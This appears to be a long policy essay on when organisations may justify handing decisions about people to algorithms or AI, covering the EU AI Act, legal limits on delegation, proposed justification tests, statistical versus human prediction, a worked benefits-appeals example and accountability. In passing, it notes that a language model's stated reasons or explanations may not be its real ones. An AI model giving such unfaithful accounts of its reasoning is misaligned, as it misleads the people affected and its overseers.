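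Lubars and Tan asked American online workers how much AI involvement they wanted in 100 tasks, from medical diagnosis to cleaning the house. On average, respondents did not prefer full automation for any task. They most often wanted a person to lead and AI to assist, and their willingness to delegate was most closely related to their trust in the AI. But only about ten people rated each task, they often disagreed, and the survey predates current AI models.

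In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) found similar reluctance when they surveyed 777 people in the United States about health insurance, hiring, prison sentences and mortgages. Respondents preferred human decisions in three of the four scenarios, citing context and factors that nobody can quantify, but they also valued the efficiency of automated systems. These choices were hypothetical and may not predict what people do. Coglianese notes that eBay customers who use the company's automated dispute tool are more likely to return than customers who never have a dispute.

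### Two limits in law

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans particular uses of AI. These include scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to them being treated badly without justification or in an unrelated context, and inferring emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons. It also bans predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality. Most of these bans concern uses that legislators considered wrong in themselves, so an organisation can't avoid them by adding a human reviewer. Some also reflect doubts about what AI can do. The Act's preamble, for example, raises concerns about the science behind emotion recognition. Article 5 does not reserve whole classes of decisions, such as child protection, for people.

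An older rule in common-law countries bars officials from passing on a power that a statute gives them unless the statute allows it, expressly or by implication. English courts let civil servants use a minister's powers in her name, partly because she answers to Parliament for what they do, but an agency cannot assume that this extends to software. Parliament can remove the doubt by legislating. For example, the UK's Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make certain benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. The rule therefore protects the legislature's choice of decision-maker, and it does not prevent the use of a machine that the legislature has authorized to decide.

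Agencies can also hand power to programmers without noticing. Citron argues that programmers who end up making policy as they write code act without legal authority.

### Delegating governance itself

Governments and companies may also ask AI systems to help write the rules for AI. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) compares this to the US Congress giving power to expert agencies. Congress often knows less about an agency's field than the agency does, and the agency may pursue its own aims. US law therefore requires Congress to supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and to speak explicitly when it delegates questions of major importance. Agencies must give their true reasons and must usually let the public comment on proposed rules.

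Caputo would apply similar conditions to AI. A system might research and propose the level of risk at which a company must evaluate a model thoroughly, while an accountable person decides whether to accept the proposal. He suggests that some matters, such as critical risk thresholds and autonomous military AI, may need human design or close human direction. He is hopeful that researchers will understand AI systems' reasons better than courts understand officials' reasons. His argument depends heavily on this, but a language model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

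### A pension, a prisoner and a child

There is little reason to apply any of these limits to calculating a pension from a complete record and a fixed formula. The pensioner can check the sum, and the agency can pay arrears if it makes a mistake. Citron treats entering social security earnings into a computer as similarly mechanical. But if the law lets an official excuse a missed deadline, the agency should keep that judgment separate from the arithmetic.

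Parole is harder because it combines a forecast with a judgment. Under Huq's limits, a machine could estimate how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, given enough past cases. But a parole board may also have to consider whether he has changed and how much risk the public should bear, and a better forecast cannot settle how much risk is acceptable. This is a reason to leave release decisions to a board that can hear the prisoner and answer for what it decides. The board could still consult a forecast, provided that it doesn't simply follow it.

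The case for a lasting limit on delegation is strongest when the state removes a child from a family. The state is using force, and the decision depends on standards that are open to interpretation, such as the child's best interests. Wrongly removing a child and leaving a child to be abused can both do permanent harm, so permanence does not settle who should decide. If a system were much better than social workers at recognising danger, they would need a good reason to ignore it. But greater accuracy would not settle how much danger justifies breaking up a family, and the parents have a strong claim to put their case to someone who can change the outcome and must answer for it. Reserving only the final order for a judge would not be enough to protect that claim, because if a score determines which families social workers investigate, the system has shaped the decision long before the parents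 reach court.

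## What must an organisation show to justify handing a decision over?

Most decisions fall outside the absolute limits on delegation, so an organisation that wants to delegate one usually has to make a case for it. Lawyers, computer scientists and policy researchers have proposed what that case should contain. They agree on much of it, but less on who must prove it and who should approve it.

### A written case and public approval

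Green wants governments to stop relying on human oversight as their main safeguard and to adopt what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would have to publish a written justification before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, and it could start only after the public or a democratically accountable body had reviewed and approved the plan.

The agency must first explain why the decision should involve an algorithm. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police, because they cross what he calls red lines. For other uses, the agency must assess how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. An algorithm is trustworthy if tests on this task show that it is accurate and fair, and if outsiders can inspect its code and training data. The evidence must be stronger when the stakes are higher. Whether staff trust the algorithm is irrelevant,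 since their trust is often misplaced.

Green sets a default for each combination of how much discretion a decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm should decide mostly or entirely by itself, and too much human involvement could make the results worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In the other two cases, people should still decide by default, and the agency may involve the algorithm only as far as rigorous research shows that it helps.

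If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must show that they do so successfully. Green suggests testing this with members of the public in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who would use the algorithm. The agency would also plan how to monitor the system after launch, for example by checking whether staff override it more often for one racial group. None of the policies he surveyed required such tests before deployment.

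He cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, as an example of how approval could work. Under a 2018 ordinance, city departments that want surveillance technology must send the council a public report on the technology's uses and effects, and the council votes after an open meeting. State and federal agencies could instead follow the American "notice-and-comment" procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and explains how the final rule responds to them.

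Green is inconsistent about untrustworthy algorithms. He writes that governments should not use an untrustworthy algorithm even with human oversight, yet his defaults allow one in decisions that need little discretion if research shows a benefit. His defaults also favour human decision-makers in three of the four combinations, however badly they currently decide. He notes that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still reform its work, but he doesn't require it to justify keeping its present methods.

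### The human rights test

Courts ask states to justify interfering with people's rights. The interference must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim and be "necessary in a democratic society". Necessity includes proportionality, which means weighing the harm against the benefit and asking whether a less restrictive measure would do. Courts usually apply this test after someone complains. Murray, in *Using Human Rights Law to Inform States’ Decisions to Deploy AI* (2020), argues that states should apply it before they deploy an AI system and record their answers.

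His main example is live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passing faces with a watchlist. "Preventing crime" is a legitimate aim but too broad to test, because it covers nearly everything the police do. Finding people with outstanding arrest warrants as they pass through a particular part of a city is specific enough. The police would then have to explain why they need to find these people and whether they are hard to find by other means. They would also have to specify how long the cameras will run, how names get onto the watchlist and who can see the data. If they later wanted to use the cameras for another purpose, they would have to repeat the analysis.

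The police must compare the cameras with what they could do without them, such as visiting a wanted person's usual haunts or interviewing relatives. The cameras may add little if the person is unlikely to walk past one. They may add more at a border, where a terrorism suspect with forged papers and some training could get through an ordinary identity check.

Murray also argues that savings should count in favour of using AI when it continues something the state already does, such as matching a traveller to her passport, because the state can spend the money on protecting other rights. If AI gives the state a new power, such as tracking people across a whole city's cameras, he argues that savings should not count, because there is no equivalent existing service to compare it with. By this rule, a benefits agency could cite savings for software that checks the same documents as its caseworkers,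 but not for software that constantly searches every claimant's bank records.

A state can't escape the test by arguing that a complex system was unpredictable, because it knew that when it chose to use the system. The test is less help against a private lender, because international human rights law expects companies to respect rights but does not currently bind them directly. The 2020 essay also concentrates on how a state shows that a system is useful and leaves harm to a later step. *Adapting a Human Rights-Based Framework to Inform Militaries' Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making Processes* (Murray, 2024) covers how armed forces can evaluate both usefulness and harm.

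### Predicting the right thing

An agency can't show that a system is necessary or trustworthy unless it knows what the system measures. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) argue that questions of validity, meaning whether a model predicts what its designers intend, come before questions of fairness. Their other two minimum conditions are that the system respects the values of the people it affects and that its results stay stable over time and in different circumstances.

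Designers can rarely observe the outcomes they care about. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) describes how data scientists build stand-ins for things such as a patient's need for care from whatever outcomes are readily available. To expose the gap between the stand-in and the real concern, Coston and colleagues suggest asking staff what they would ask an oracle that knew the future. A child welfare hotline worker, who decides which reports to investigate, might ask whether a child will be harmed or neglected in the next year. The agency can't answer that from its records. They show whether someone reported the family again, but poor families and families of colour are reported again more often whatever the true risk. They also show whether the agency removed the child from home, but generally only for families it investigated.

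Past decisions also distort such records by changing the outcomes they record. Suppose an investigator visits a family and arranges help, and the child does well. A model trained on that outcome may rate similar families as low-risk and screen them out, even though they gain most from a visit.

A proxy can still be a good measure of the outcome it stands in for. The Allegheny County screening tool predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home. Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues found that children with higher scores were also more likely to go to hospital with an injury. This is better evidence of validity than accuracy on removals alone, because hospital visits do not depend on the agency's decisions in the same way.

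Coston and colleagues turn these questions into the outline of a written exercise for agencies, but they illustrate it with invented answers and do not test whether it changes anyone's mind. They prefer it to a checklist of steps to complete before release, because such a checklist assumes that the release will happen. An agency should also be wary of a vendor's test scores. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) explains that a benchmark score measures performance only on a particular dataset and task, and that any broader conclusion needs further assumptions.

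Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, offers a statistical test for one part of validity. It checks whether a model predicts the outcomes it should better than one it shouldn't, such as race. If *L* is the model's prediction error, the model should satisfy

E[*L*(race)] > E[*L*(success)]

for every acceptable measure of success. The analyst first rescales the model's scores into probabilities, separately for each outcome. For each person, she then ranks the outcomes by how well the scores predicted them, and tests whether race tends to rank worse than the measures of success.

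Coston applied this test to a model that predicted law school applicants' first-year grades from their entrance test scores and college grades. The model passed for gender but failed for race. For 91% of students, it predicted whether they were white better than it predicted any of three measures of success. A version trained to hide race also failed.

Part of this result comes from lopsided data. Because 93% of the students were white, a forecast that ignored their applications and gave everyone a 93% chance of being white would have a small error for most of them. First-year grades, split at the median, are more evenly divided, so they lack this advantage, and rescaling doesn't remove the difference. But AUC, a measure that the groups' sizes don't affect, also supports the finding. It is the chance that a model scores a random member of one group above a random member of another, so 0.5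 is no better than guessing. The model's AUC was 0.89 for race and 0.63 for first-year grades.

The risk tool COMPAS also failed the test of whether it predicts re-arrest better than it predicts whether someone is under 25 or Black, although it failed very narrowly on race. Coston treats a failure as inconclusive because the sample may be too small to show a difference. Passing is necessary but not sufficient, since a tool could pass and still predict arrests rather than crimes.

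### Seven flaws in predictive optimization

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue more broadly against basing decisions about people on predictions of their futures. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 applications of this approach, and examined eight widely used, high-stakes ones, including COMPAS, the Allegheny tool, HireVue's hiring software and Upstart's lending model. They checked each for seven flaws that they argue no technical fix can easily remove.

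| Flaw | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction without a remedy | A correct forecast doesn't show what would help | A college rightly predicts that a student will drop out, but she is moving to another city, so tutoring won't keep her |
| Wrong target | The measured outcome differs from the one that matters | A pretrial tool predicts arrests because nobody can record every crime |
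| Shifting population | The people judged differ from those in the training data | Violent reoffending in some places was under a tenth of the rate in a pretrial tool's data, which led to excessive detention |
| Limits to prediction | Nobody can forecast much of what happens to individuals | Epic, a health software company, claimed an AUC of at least 0.76 for its sepsis tool, but a later study found 0.63 |
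| Unequal errors | If an outcome is more common in one group, a score that means the same for both groups gives them different false-alarm rates | COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones |
| No real way to contest | Explaining and reviewing decisions uses up the time that automation saves | A fault distorted some of Allegheny's risk scores, and the families had no way to find out |
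| Gaming | People adapt to the measure, so it stops measuring what it did | A proposed kidney transplant score would have favoured patients whose kidneys failed young |

Wang and colleagues found some evidence of every flaw in all eight systems. But in more than half of the 56 combinations of flaw and system, the evidence was partial or circumstantial, which they attribute to secretive companies and a lack of research. They chose prominent systems and drew the flaws from published criticism, so the results don't show how common the flaws are in ordinary uses. It is also easier to show that a system falls short of its developer's promises than to show that people would be better off without it.

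The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues defend using prediction for decisions that require only a forecast. You can decide whether to carry an umbrella, for example, without knowing how to stop the rain. They apply this to hip and knee replacements, which do little good for patients who die soon afterwards. Reallocating the riskiest tenth of operations would avoid 10,512 futile ones, but it would also postpone surgery for 38,533 patients who would have lived. Wang and colleagues object to that ratio and to forecasting death without considering how much each patient would gain from surgery. But other patients would benefit from the freed operations, so we can't tell from the ratio alone whether the change is worthwhile.

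Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive optimization should be presumed illegitimate until its developer shows how it avoids the flaws. They provide 27 questions about these flaws, which campaigners can put to an agency and developers can use to check their own work. More justification is needed when a government makes the decision, the consequences are severe, the decision imposes a burden such as detention, or people can't go elsewhere. A travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday so it can send them adverts needs little justification.

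Wang and colleagues also want organisations to consider replacing prediction with other ways of deciding. A university could draw lots among applicants who meet a minimum standard. When Covid-19 vaccines were scarce, American authorities prioritised groups defined by age, occupation and health instead of calculating each person's risk of death. People could understand these categories, argue about them and roughly predict when their turn would come. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed predictive system may be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harm.

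### Do the flaws carry over to language models?

None of those eight systems was a general-purpose language model. A summary of the research for general readers, *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, contrasts the excitement about language models with the "far more consequential" spread of predictive tools. Agencies have since begun planning to use language models in decisions about people, as Nevada did for unemployment hearings.

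Whether the flaws apply depends on the task. Most of them apply when the task is to forecast a person's future, as when a lender uses a language model to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. The forecast can't account for the job she will lose next spring, and even a correct forecast won't show which repayment plan would help her. The problem of unequal errors arises for any such score, whatever kind of model produces it.

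Whether a claimant had good cause to leave her last job is a question about the past, so limits on predicting the future don't apply. The agency deciding her claim also doesn't have to choose a training target, because it can put the legal test in the model's instructions. But it must still decide what counts as a right answer when it tests the model. If it counts agreement with past rulings as right, the model will score well for repeating their mistakes.

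The other flaws take a different form with language models. A model trained on a wide range of text may handle unusual cases better than one trained on a single county's records, but the agency still needs evidence from its own files, and new evidence if the vendor replaces the model. Contesting a decision could become easier, since a claimant can discuss it with a language model in ordinary words, though the model's explanation may not be the real reason for the decision. Gaming the system could also become easier, since job applicants who already fill their CVs with keywords to get past screening software can now use a language model to do it.

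The presumption of illegitimacy therefore applies to language models that forecast what people will do, but not automatically to those that assess past facts. Critics of that second use need separate evidence, and so does an agency that wants to justify it.

### What the proposals have in common

If the housing agency wants software to refuse claims, these proposals together would require it to state a purpose narrow enough to test, such as "halving the wait for a decision without more wrongful refusals" rather than "modernising the service". It would also have to explain why it rejected less drastic changes, and provide evidence about its own claimants and how its own staff would use the system.

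The agency would also have to consider how the system affects the people it judges, including those it judges correctly. Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction Performativity and Potential Outcomes*, argue that predictions used to allocate social goods must be able to serve as public reasons, which people broadly accept as a plausible basis for action. A claimant could dispute being told "your income is above the limit", but she could do little with "people like you tend to leave their tenancies early". To challenge a decision, she would also need access to the data about her and someone able to change the result.

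The proposals give less attention to how the agency could withdraw the system. Green wants monitoring after launch, and Coston and colleagues warn that a change of policy or population can undermine a model that once worked. But monitoring is little use if the agency can no longer withdraw the system. The agency's justification should state in advance which results would make it stop using the system, and who would then decide the claims.

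### Who must prove it, and who approves

Green puts the burden of proof on the agency, and Murray puts it on the state. Wang and colleagues put it on both developers and the organisations that use their systems, because campaigners have so far had to prove harm one system at a time. This makes practical sense because the agency and its vendor have the data and the contract, while a claimant sees only her own refusal.

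Defenders of automation can reply that a presumption against change also harms people. If caseworkers wrongly refuse many claims, more people lose support while the agency gathers proof, and a small agency may never be able to afford to gather it. This is a good reason to match the burden of proof to the stakes, as Green and Wang and colleagues do, and to ask the agency how well its present system works. It does not justify moving the burden to claimants, who can't produce the evidence.

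The proposals differ more over who should approve the decision to delegate. Green requires a public decision, while Murray has the state justify its own choice, which courts may later review. Coston and colleagues' exercise takes place largely inside the organisation. It could improve the decision, but by Bovens's definition a team that answers its own questions has not given an account to a forum. Wang and colleagues would stop developers who lack good answers to the questions they set, but they don't give any body the power to do so.

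Public approval may not protect people who claim housing support, because they are a minority of voters. A council might approve a system that treats them badly because it saves everyone else money. The human rights test protects them better, but a court applying it can't tell a town how to spend its budget. A public agency making high-stakes decisions therefore has reason to meet the human rights test and win public approval. A private employer has no council to ask, and these proposals don't provide an obvious substitute.

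### Evidence for the usual reasons

Organisations tend to give the same few reasons for automating, and each needs its own evidence.

The agency needs evidence that the system is accurate for people like those it will judge, measured on an outcome that reflects what the decision is about. If staff will use the system's advice, the agency must measure the accuracy of the decisions they make with it. A developer's own accuracy figure isn't enough, as Epic's sepsis tool shows. Whether outperforming current staff would justify the change is a separate question.

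**Consistency.** The agency should first show that its current decisions are inconsistent, for instance by giving several caseworkers the same files. If they disagree, it has to check whether they differ arbitrarily or because some noticed a relevant fact that others missed. The software must also treat near-identical cases alike. This is a particular concern with a language model, whose answer may change with the wording of a claim. Coston and colleagues point out that reliability doesn't establish validity, because a system can make the same mistake every time.

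A fair estimate of a system's cost includes explanations, appeals, monitoring and correcting errors, as well as the licence fee. Wang and colleagues judged that none of the eight systems they examined gave people a satisfactory way to contest decisions, so some of the advertised savings may have come from not providing one. The agency should also estimate the cost of a simpler tool. Wang and colleagues cite research in which formulas that staff could work out by hand were about as accurate as machine learning across a range of tasks.

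An organisation that justifies automation by its speed should measure how long claimants wait for the right decision, including any appeal, because that is the delay that matters to them. Upstart has advertised that 73% of its loans are fully automated, but that figure doesn't show how many applicants got the right answer. The organisation should also find out where its delays occur. If claims wait six weeks for a landlord's documents, software that decides them in seconds will barely shorten the process.

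An agency that delegates decisions because it is short of staff should show that it tried to recruit and that it can't reduce the work by simplifying its rules. It must also count the people it will need to review outputs and hear appeals, since it may not have enough staff to supervise the software either. Sometimes the real shortage is of the thing people are applying for. If a city has 100 flats and 2,000 eligible families, software can rank the families faster than caseworkers can, but 1,900 families will still not get a flat.

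## Is it enough that the system does better than people?

When asked for a long written justification, supporters of automation reply that an organisation should use a system if it makes fewer mistakes than the people who do the job now. A lot of evidence supports their view.

### A century of comparisons

In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois parole board to predict which prisoners would reoffend after release. He chose 21 factors, including a man's age, his offence and whether he had held a job, and gave each man a point for every factor in his favour. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 with fewer than five. Burgess also compared his method with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists. The first was correct for 85% of the men he expected to keep to their parole and 30% of those he expected to break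 it. The second was correct for 80% and 51%, and Burgess's method for 86% and 51%. The method also gave a prediction for every man, whereas the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

Recht (2025) retells this study in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* because it is the earliest one in Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl, a psychologist, used "clinical" for whatever goes on in an expert's head and "statistical" for predictions that follow a rule based on how often similar past cases had each outcome. He found that when both had the same information and there were only a few possible outcomes, the rule was seldom less accurate than the expert and often much more accurate.

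Later reviews also found that rules usually match or beat experts. William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 predictions in 2000. Rules beat experts by about five percentage points or more in 46% of them, the two were roughly level in 48%, and experts did substantially better in fewer than 6%. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues examined 48 predictions in 2006, and the corresponding figures were 52%, 38% and 10%. When the two perform equally well, the rule is still preferable if it costs less to run. Yet according to *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection*, many practitioners don't use such rules because their own decisions don't seem poor to them.

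AI systems now also do well on open-ended questions, such as what is causing a patient's unexplained illness, which Meehl thought would still need an expert. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, simulates a panel of clinical experts. Reuters explains in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) that it decides what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and revises its hypotheses as results arrive. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was right on 80% of typical emergency department cases and physicians on 47%. On 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with textbooks and online references and 22% for physicians without them.

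Those cases were simulations. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study compared the system with individual physicians rather than specialist teams and did not measure patient outcomes. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital. But epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) reports another study in which o1, an OpenAI model since surpassed by newer ones, outperformed physicians on tasks that included real emergency department cases. The gaps in the evidence are a reason to test these systems in hospitals, but not to expect that doctors will do better.

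### Keeping people in charge is also a choice

If the emergency results carried over to a hospital, 33 more patients in every hundred would get the right diagnosis. A hospital that declined to use the system would leave those patients misdiagnosed. They could reasonably ask why, but they probably never would, because organisations rarely announce a decision to carry on as before.

Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue in *Algorithm v. Algorithm* that government already runs on algorithms, in the form of human brains and official procedures, and that these suffer from fatigue, poor memory, racial prejudice and groupthink. For them, the question is whether human or digital algorithms work better. In The Regulatory Review, Coglianese adds that some people wait years for an official to decide their case. He also argues that engineers can in principle correct a model's bias mathematically, while prejudice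 in people can be very hard to remove.

Coglianese and Lai are right that an organisation should have to defend its choice whether it delegates decisions to an AI system or leaves them to people, but the two defences need not be the same. An agency that keeps its caseworkers doesn't have to show again that they may decide claims. But it should know how often they are wrong and be able to explain why it isn't doing more about it. As evidence grows that a system would do better, the agency has a weaker case for keeping caseworkers just because it has always used them.

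Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, call the case for replacing bad human judgement the "Awful Human Argument" and consider it far too optimistic about decisions that concern people. The argument also doesn't show that an AI system is the right remedy. Proof that caseworkers make many mistakes is a reason to change something, but the agency could train them better, hire more of them or simplify the rules they apply. Coglianese and Lai themselves want officials to ask case by case whether a system would bring a demonstrable improvement.

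### Who picks the yardstick?

Recht accepts Meehl's evidence but argues that statistical rules win almost by definition. Suppose a forecaster gives each person *i* a probability *pᵢ* of reoffending, and *yᵢ* is 1 if the person reoffends and 0 if not. A popular measure of error, the Brier score, averages the squared gaps over *N* people:

(1/*N*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

Lower is better. Under Meehl's terms, people with identical records must receive identical forecasts. If a share *q* of the people with a certain record reoffend, a forecast of *p* for all of them has an average error of

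*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

which is smallest when *p* = *q*. If 30 in every 100 men with the same record reoffend, for example, the best possible forecast for each of them is 30%. It scores 0.21, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25. So as long as the future resembles the past, a forecaster does best by counting past cases, which is how a statistical rule works. Recht calls this "metrical determinism": whoever chooses the measure has largely chosen the winning method.

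An expert could still predict better than a statistical table by noticing something that isn't in the record. In Meehl's example, a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Meehl agreed that a person might spot this even though it isn't in the table. He would then have counted how often experts are right when they say a case is different, and ignored them if they did worse than the table. An agency can do the same by recording each time a caseworker disagrees with the system and later checking which was right.

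Recht's claim that the contest is rigged goes too far where the score measures what people care about. Someone who qualifies for housing support mostly wants the agency to say so, and a count of wrongful refusals measures this fairly well. The claim is stronger when the score omits something important. The Microsoft study measured accuracy as the share of cases in which the system named the expected diagnosis, but a patient also needs safe treatment while the diagnosis is still uncertain. Recht observes that doctors and judges often consider benefits that no actuarial measure records, and that people care more about how a decision affects them than about its average effect.

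A system's lead over human experts can also disappear as the population changes. Recht notes that medical risk scores may stay the same for decades even though they stop working well within years. An agency that compared its system with its staff three years ago may no longer know which is better.

### When a good forecast helps nobody

A forecast is useful only if it helps someone act better, and Wang and colleagues included prediction without a remedy among the seven flaws they identified. One American programme scored unemployment insurance claimants from 1 to 20 on how long they were likely to stay on benefits. Officials required those with high scores to attend employment and training services. In 2003, Black and colleagues found a model that predicted time on benefits better than earlier models in other states. But a person's predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how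 much the services helped them.

In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) use this case to distinguish two ways of choosing whom to help. Let *Y*(0) be a person's outcome without the service, *Y*(1) the outcome with it, and *X* what the agency knows about the person.

| Approach | What the agency estimates | Who gets the service |
|---|---|---|
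| By risk | E[*Y*(0) \| *X*] | People who would do worst without it |
| By effect | E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) \| *X*] | People whom it would help most |

Predicting more accurately how people will fare may not help an agency estimate how much a service would change their outcomes. Each person either receives the service or doesn't, so past records never contain both outcomes for the same person. A high accuracy score on those records therefore can't show that the service helped the right people. To find out, the agency needs an experiment or assumptions strong enough to replace one.

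An agency may still want to help the worst-off first, even if others would benefit more. Liu and colleagues accept that the moral reasons for this can be strong, but they want the agency to debate the priority openly. Predicting who is at risk is enough when a remedy works for nearly everyone. Researchers in Los Angeles County have used records from several public services to predict who will become homeless, so that outreach workers can offer them cash. If a large payment keeps almost anyone housed, it doesn't matter much that it helps some people more than others.

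Trials and field studies have had mixed results. At Georgia State University, a six-year randomised trial found that an advising programme guided by student data raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. But an observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts suggested that it had little or no effect on students' success. Staff may also ignore good advice. In another trial, caseworkers largely disregarded a tool that recommended the most effective employment programme for each jobseeker.

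### Fewer errors, more people left wrong

At a benefits agency, more accurate decisions may not lead directly to better outcomes, even though paying a claim is itself the remedy, because outcomes also depend on what happens after a mistake.

Imagine an agency that decides 100,000 claims a year. Its staff get 8% of them wrong, and a system would get 5% wrong. To keep the example simple, suppose that every error is a wrongful refusal. Appeals correct 60% of the staff's errors, but they would correct only 20% of the system's, because claimants can't tell which fact the system misread. If *e* is the error rate and *c* is the share of errors that appeals correct, the number of people left with a wrong decision is

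100,000 × *e* × (1 − *c*)

| Process | Wrong at first | Corrected on appeal | Left wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, as now | 8,000 | 4,800 | 3,200 |
| System, as offered | 5,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| System, with appeals that correct half its errors | 5,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Staff, with a clearer application form | 6,000 | 3,600 | 2,400 |
| System, with the clearer form and the better appeals | 4,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

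The system makes 3,000 fewer mistakes than the staff, but it leaves 800 more people without money they are owed, because 80% of its errors go uncorrected, compared with 40% of theirs. To leave no more people underpaid than the staff do, it would need an error rate of 4%, half of theirs.

Better appeals would also reverse the result. Even with its error rate still at 5%, the system would leave no more people with a wrong decision than the present process does once appeals corrected 36% of its mistakes. To achieve this, the agency might tell each claimant which facts the system relied on, and have a caseworker who has not seen the system's answer decide the appeal. If appeals corrected half the errors, 2,500 people would be left with a wrong decision, 700 fewer than now. An agency that could arrange this but chose to keep its present process would be accountable for the 700 additional wrong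 decisions.

The choice to count only the errors that survive appeal favors the staff, because it leaves out the harm done while people wait. Under the present process, 4,800 people a year win their money on appeal, but they may go without it for months first. Suppose a refusal the agency later corrects does a fraction *w* of the harm of one it never corrects. The total harm is then 3,200 + 4,800*w* with staff and 4,000 + 1,000*w* with the system as offered. These are equal when *w* is 800/3,800, or about 0.21. If waiting for an appeal is more than about a fifth as bad as never getting the money, the system does less harm even with its poor appeals. For a claimant who is evicted while she waits, *w* could be close to 1.

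The agency can't work out *w* from either error rate. It has to find out what happens to people while they wait, and someone has to judge how much that matters.

### Whole process against whole process

The agency should therefore compare whole processes, from the application form to the last appeal, and count delays and costs as well as errors. It should also look at whom the errors affect. The system may wrongly refuse different people than caseworkers would have, and some groups may be less able to appeal.

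One of the options should be the best reform that does not involve automation. Liu and colleagues use Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang's term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organisation would do without a predictive model, which is usually to apply manual rules about who has priority. An agency should consider what it could do as well as what it would do by default. In the invented example, a clearer form that cut the staff's error rate to 6% would leave 2,400 people with wrong decisions, slightly fewer than the system with better appeals.

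A clearer form might help the system too. If it cut the system's error rate to 4%, 2,000 people would be left with a wrong decision, 1,200 fewer than today. Automation would account for only 400 of that reduction, because the existing staff would have achieved the other 800 with the new form. If the agency could instead spend the system's budget on improving appeals against staff decisions, so that two-thirds of staff errors were corrected, both processes would leave the same number of people with a wrong decision.

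When an agency distributes something scarce, the alternative to targeting it better is often to provide more of it. Liu and colleagues cite theoretical work by Juan Carlos Perdomo, who found that where resources are very scarce, adding to them typically does more good than targeting them better. But costs can change which option is better. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) models an anti-poverty programme in Ethiopia, where it costs about $13 to survey a household's circumstances and $100 to pay it a transfer, after adjusting for local prices. Paying more households improved welfare far more than surveying more of them, but after accounting for cost, the two were equally good value for a programme that could pay 5% of households. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) makes a similar comparison for long-term unemployment, between predicting more accurately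 and screening more people at the same accuracy.

Supporters of automation can fairly object that a reform that exists only on paper will look better than any real system. Agencies have promised simpler forms before and not delivered them. Each option in the comparison should therefore have a realistic budget and deadline, and the agency should test the new form on real applicants, as it would the software. If the agency rejects the system in favour of the form but never introduces the form, it has in practice chosen to leave 3,200 people a year with the wrong decision.

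## Who answers for the choice when many people shaped it?

A forum examining an agency's choice to automate its refusals or keep its caseworkers needs someone to question, and that person can be hard to find. At a housing agency, for example, a minister may have promised shorter waits. A consultant then recommended software, a procurement officer ran the tender, a vendor decided what its score would measure, and a manager told caseworkers to follow the score. Each can truthfully say that someone else made the real decision.

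Writing about computer systems in the 1990s, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac 25* lists it among the four barriers to accountability she identified, along with "bugs", blaming the computer, and owning software without being liable for it. The piece illustrates them with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. When many people shape a choice to delegate, it can be hard to work out who decided to use the software, even if it has no bugs and nobody has been hurt.

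### Imperfect delegation

Loi and Spielkamp describe three ways delegating to a computer falls short of full human control. Their case of a human-resources employee who uses CV-scanning software is an example of *distributed responsibility*, because punishing her alone for an unfair result would overlook her managers' part in it.

*Induced acceptance* means relying on a system built for someone else's goals because avoiding it would mean giving up too much. For example, a woman joins a social network because all her friends use it, even though its algorithm is designed to keep her looking at a screen and she would be happier going out with them. A public body is in a similar position if it buys software that puts the designer's goals first. If citizens can question the public body but not the designer, their right to answers is only formal.

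In *acceptance through ignorance*, people rely on a system they don't understand. Loi and Spielkamp imagine a man who signs a dating app's consent form without realising he has joined an experiment. The app pairs him with the person its algorithm rates as his worst match, and she becomes his first partner because she is nothing like the person he thought he wanted. The result is good, but he had no meaningful control over it.

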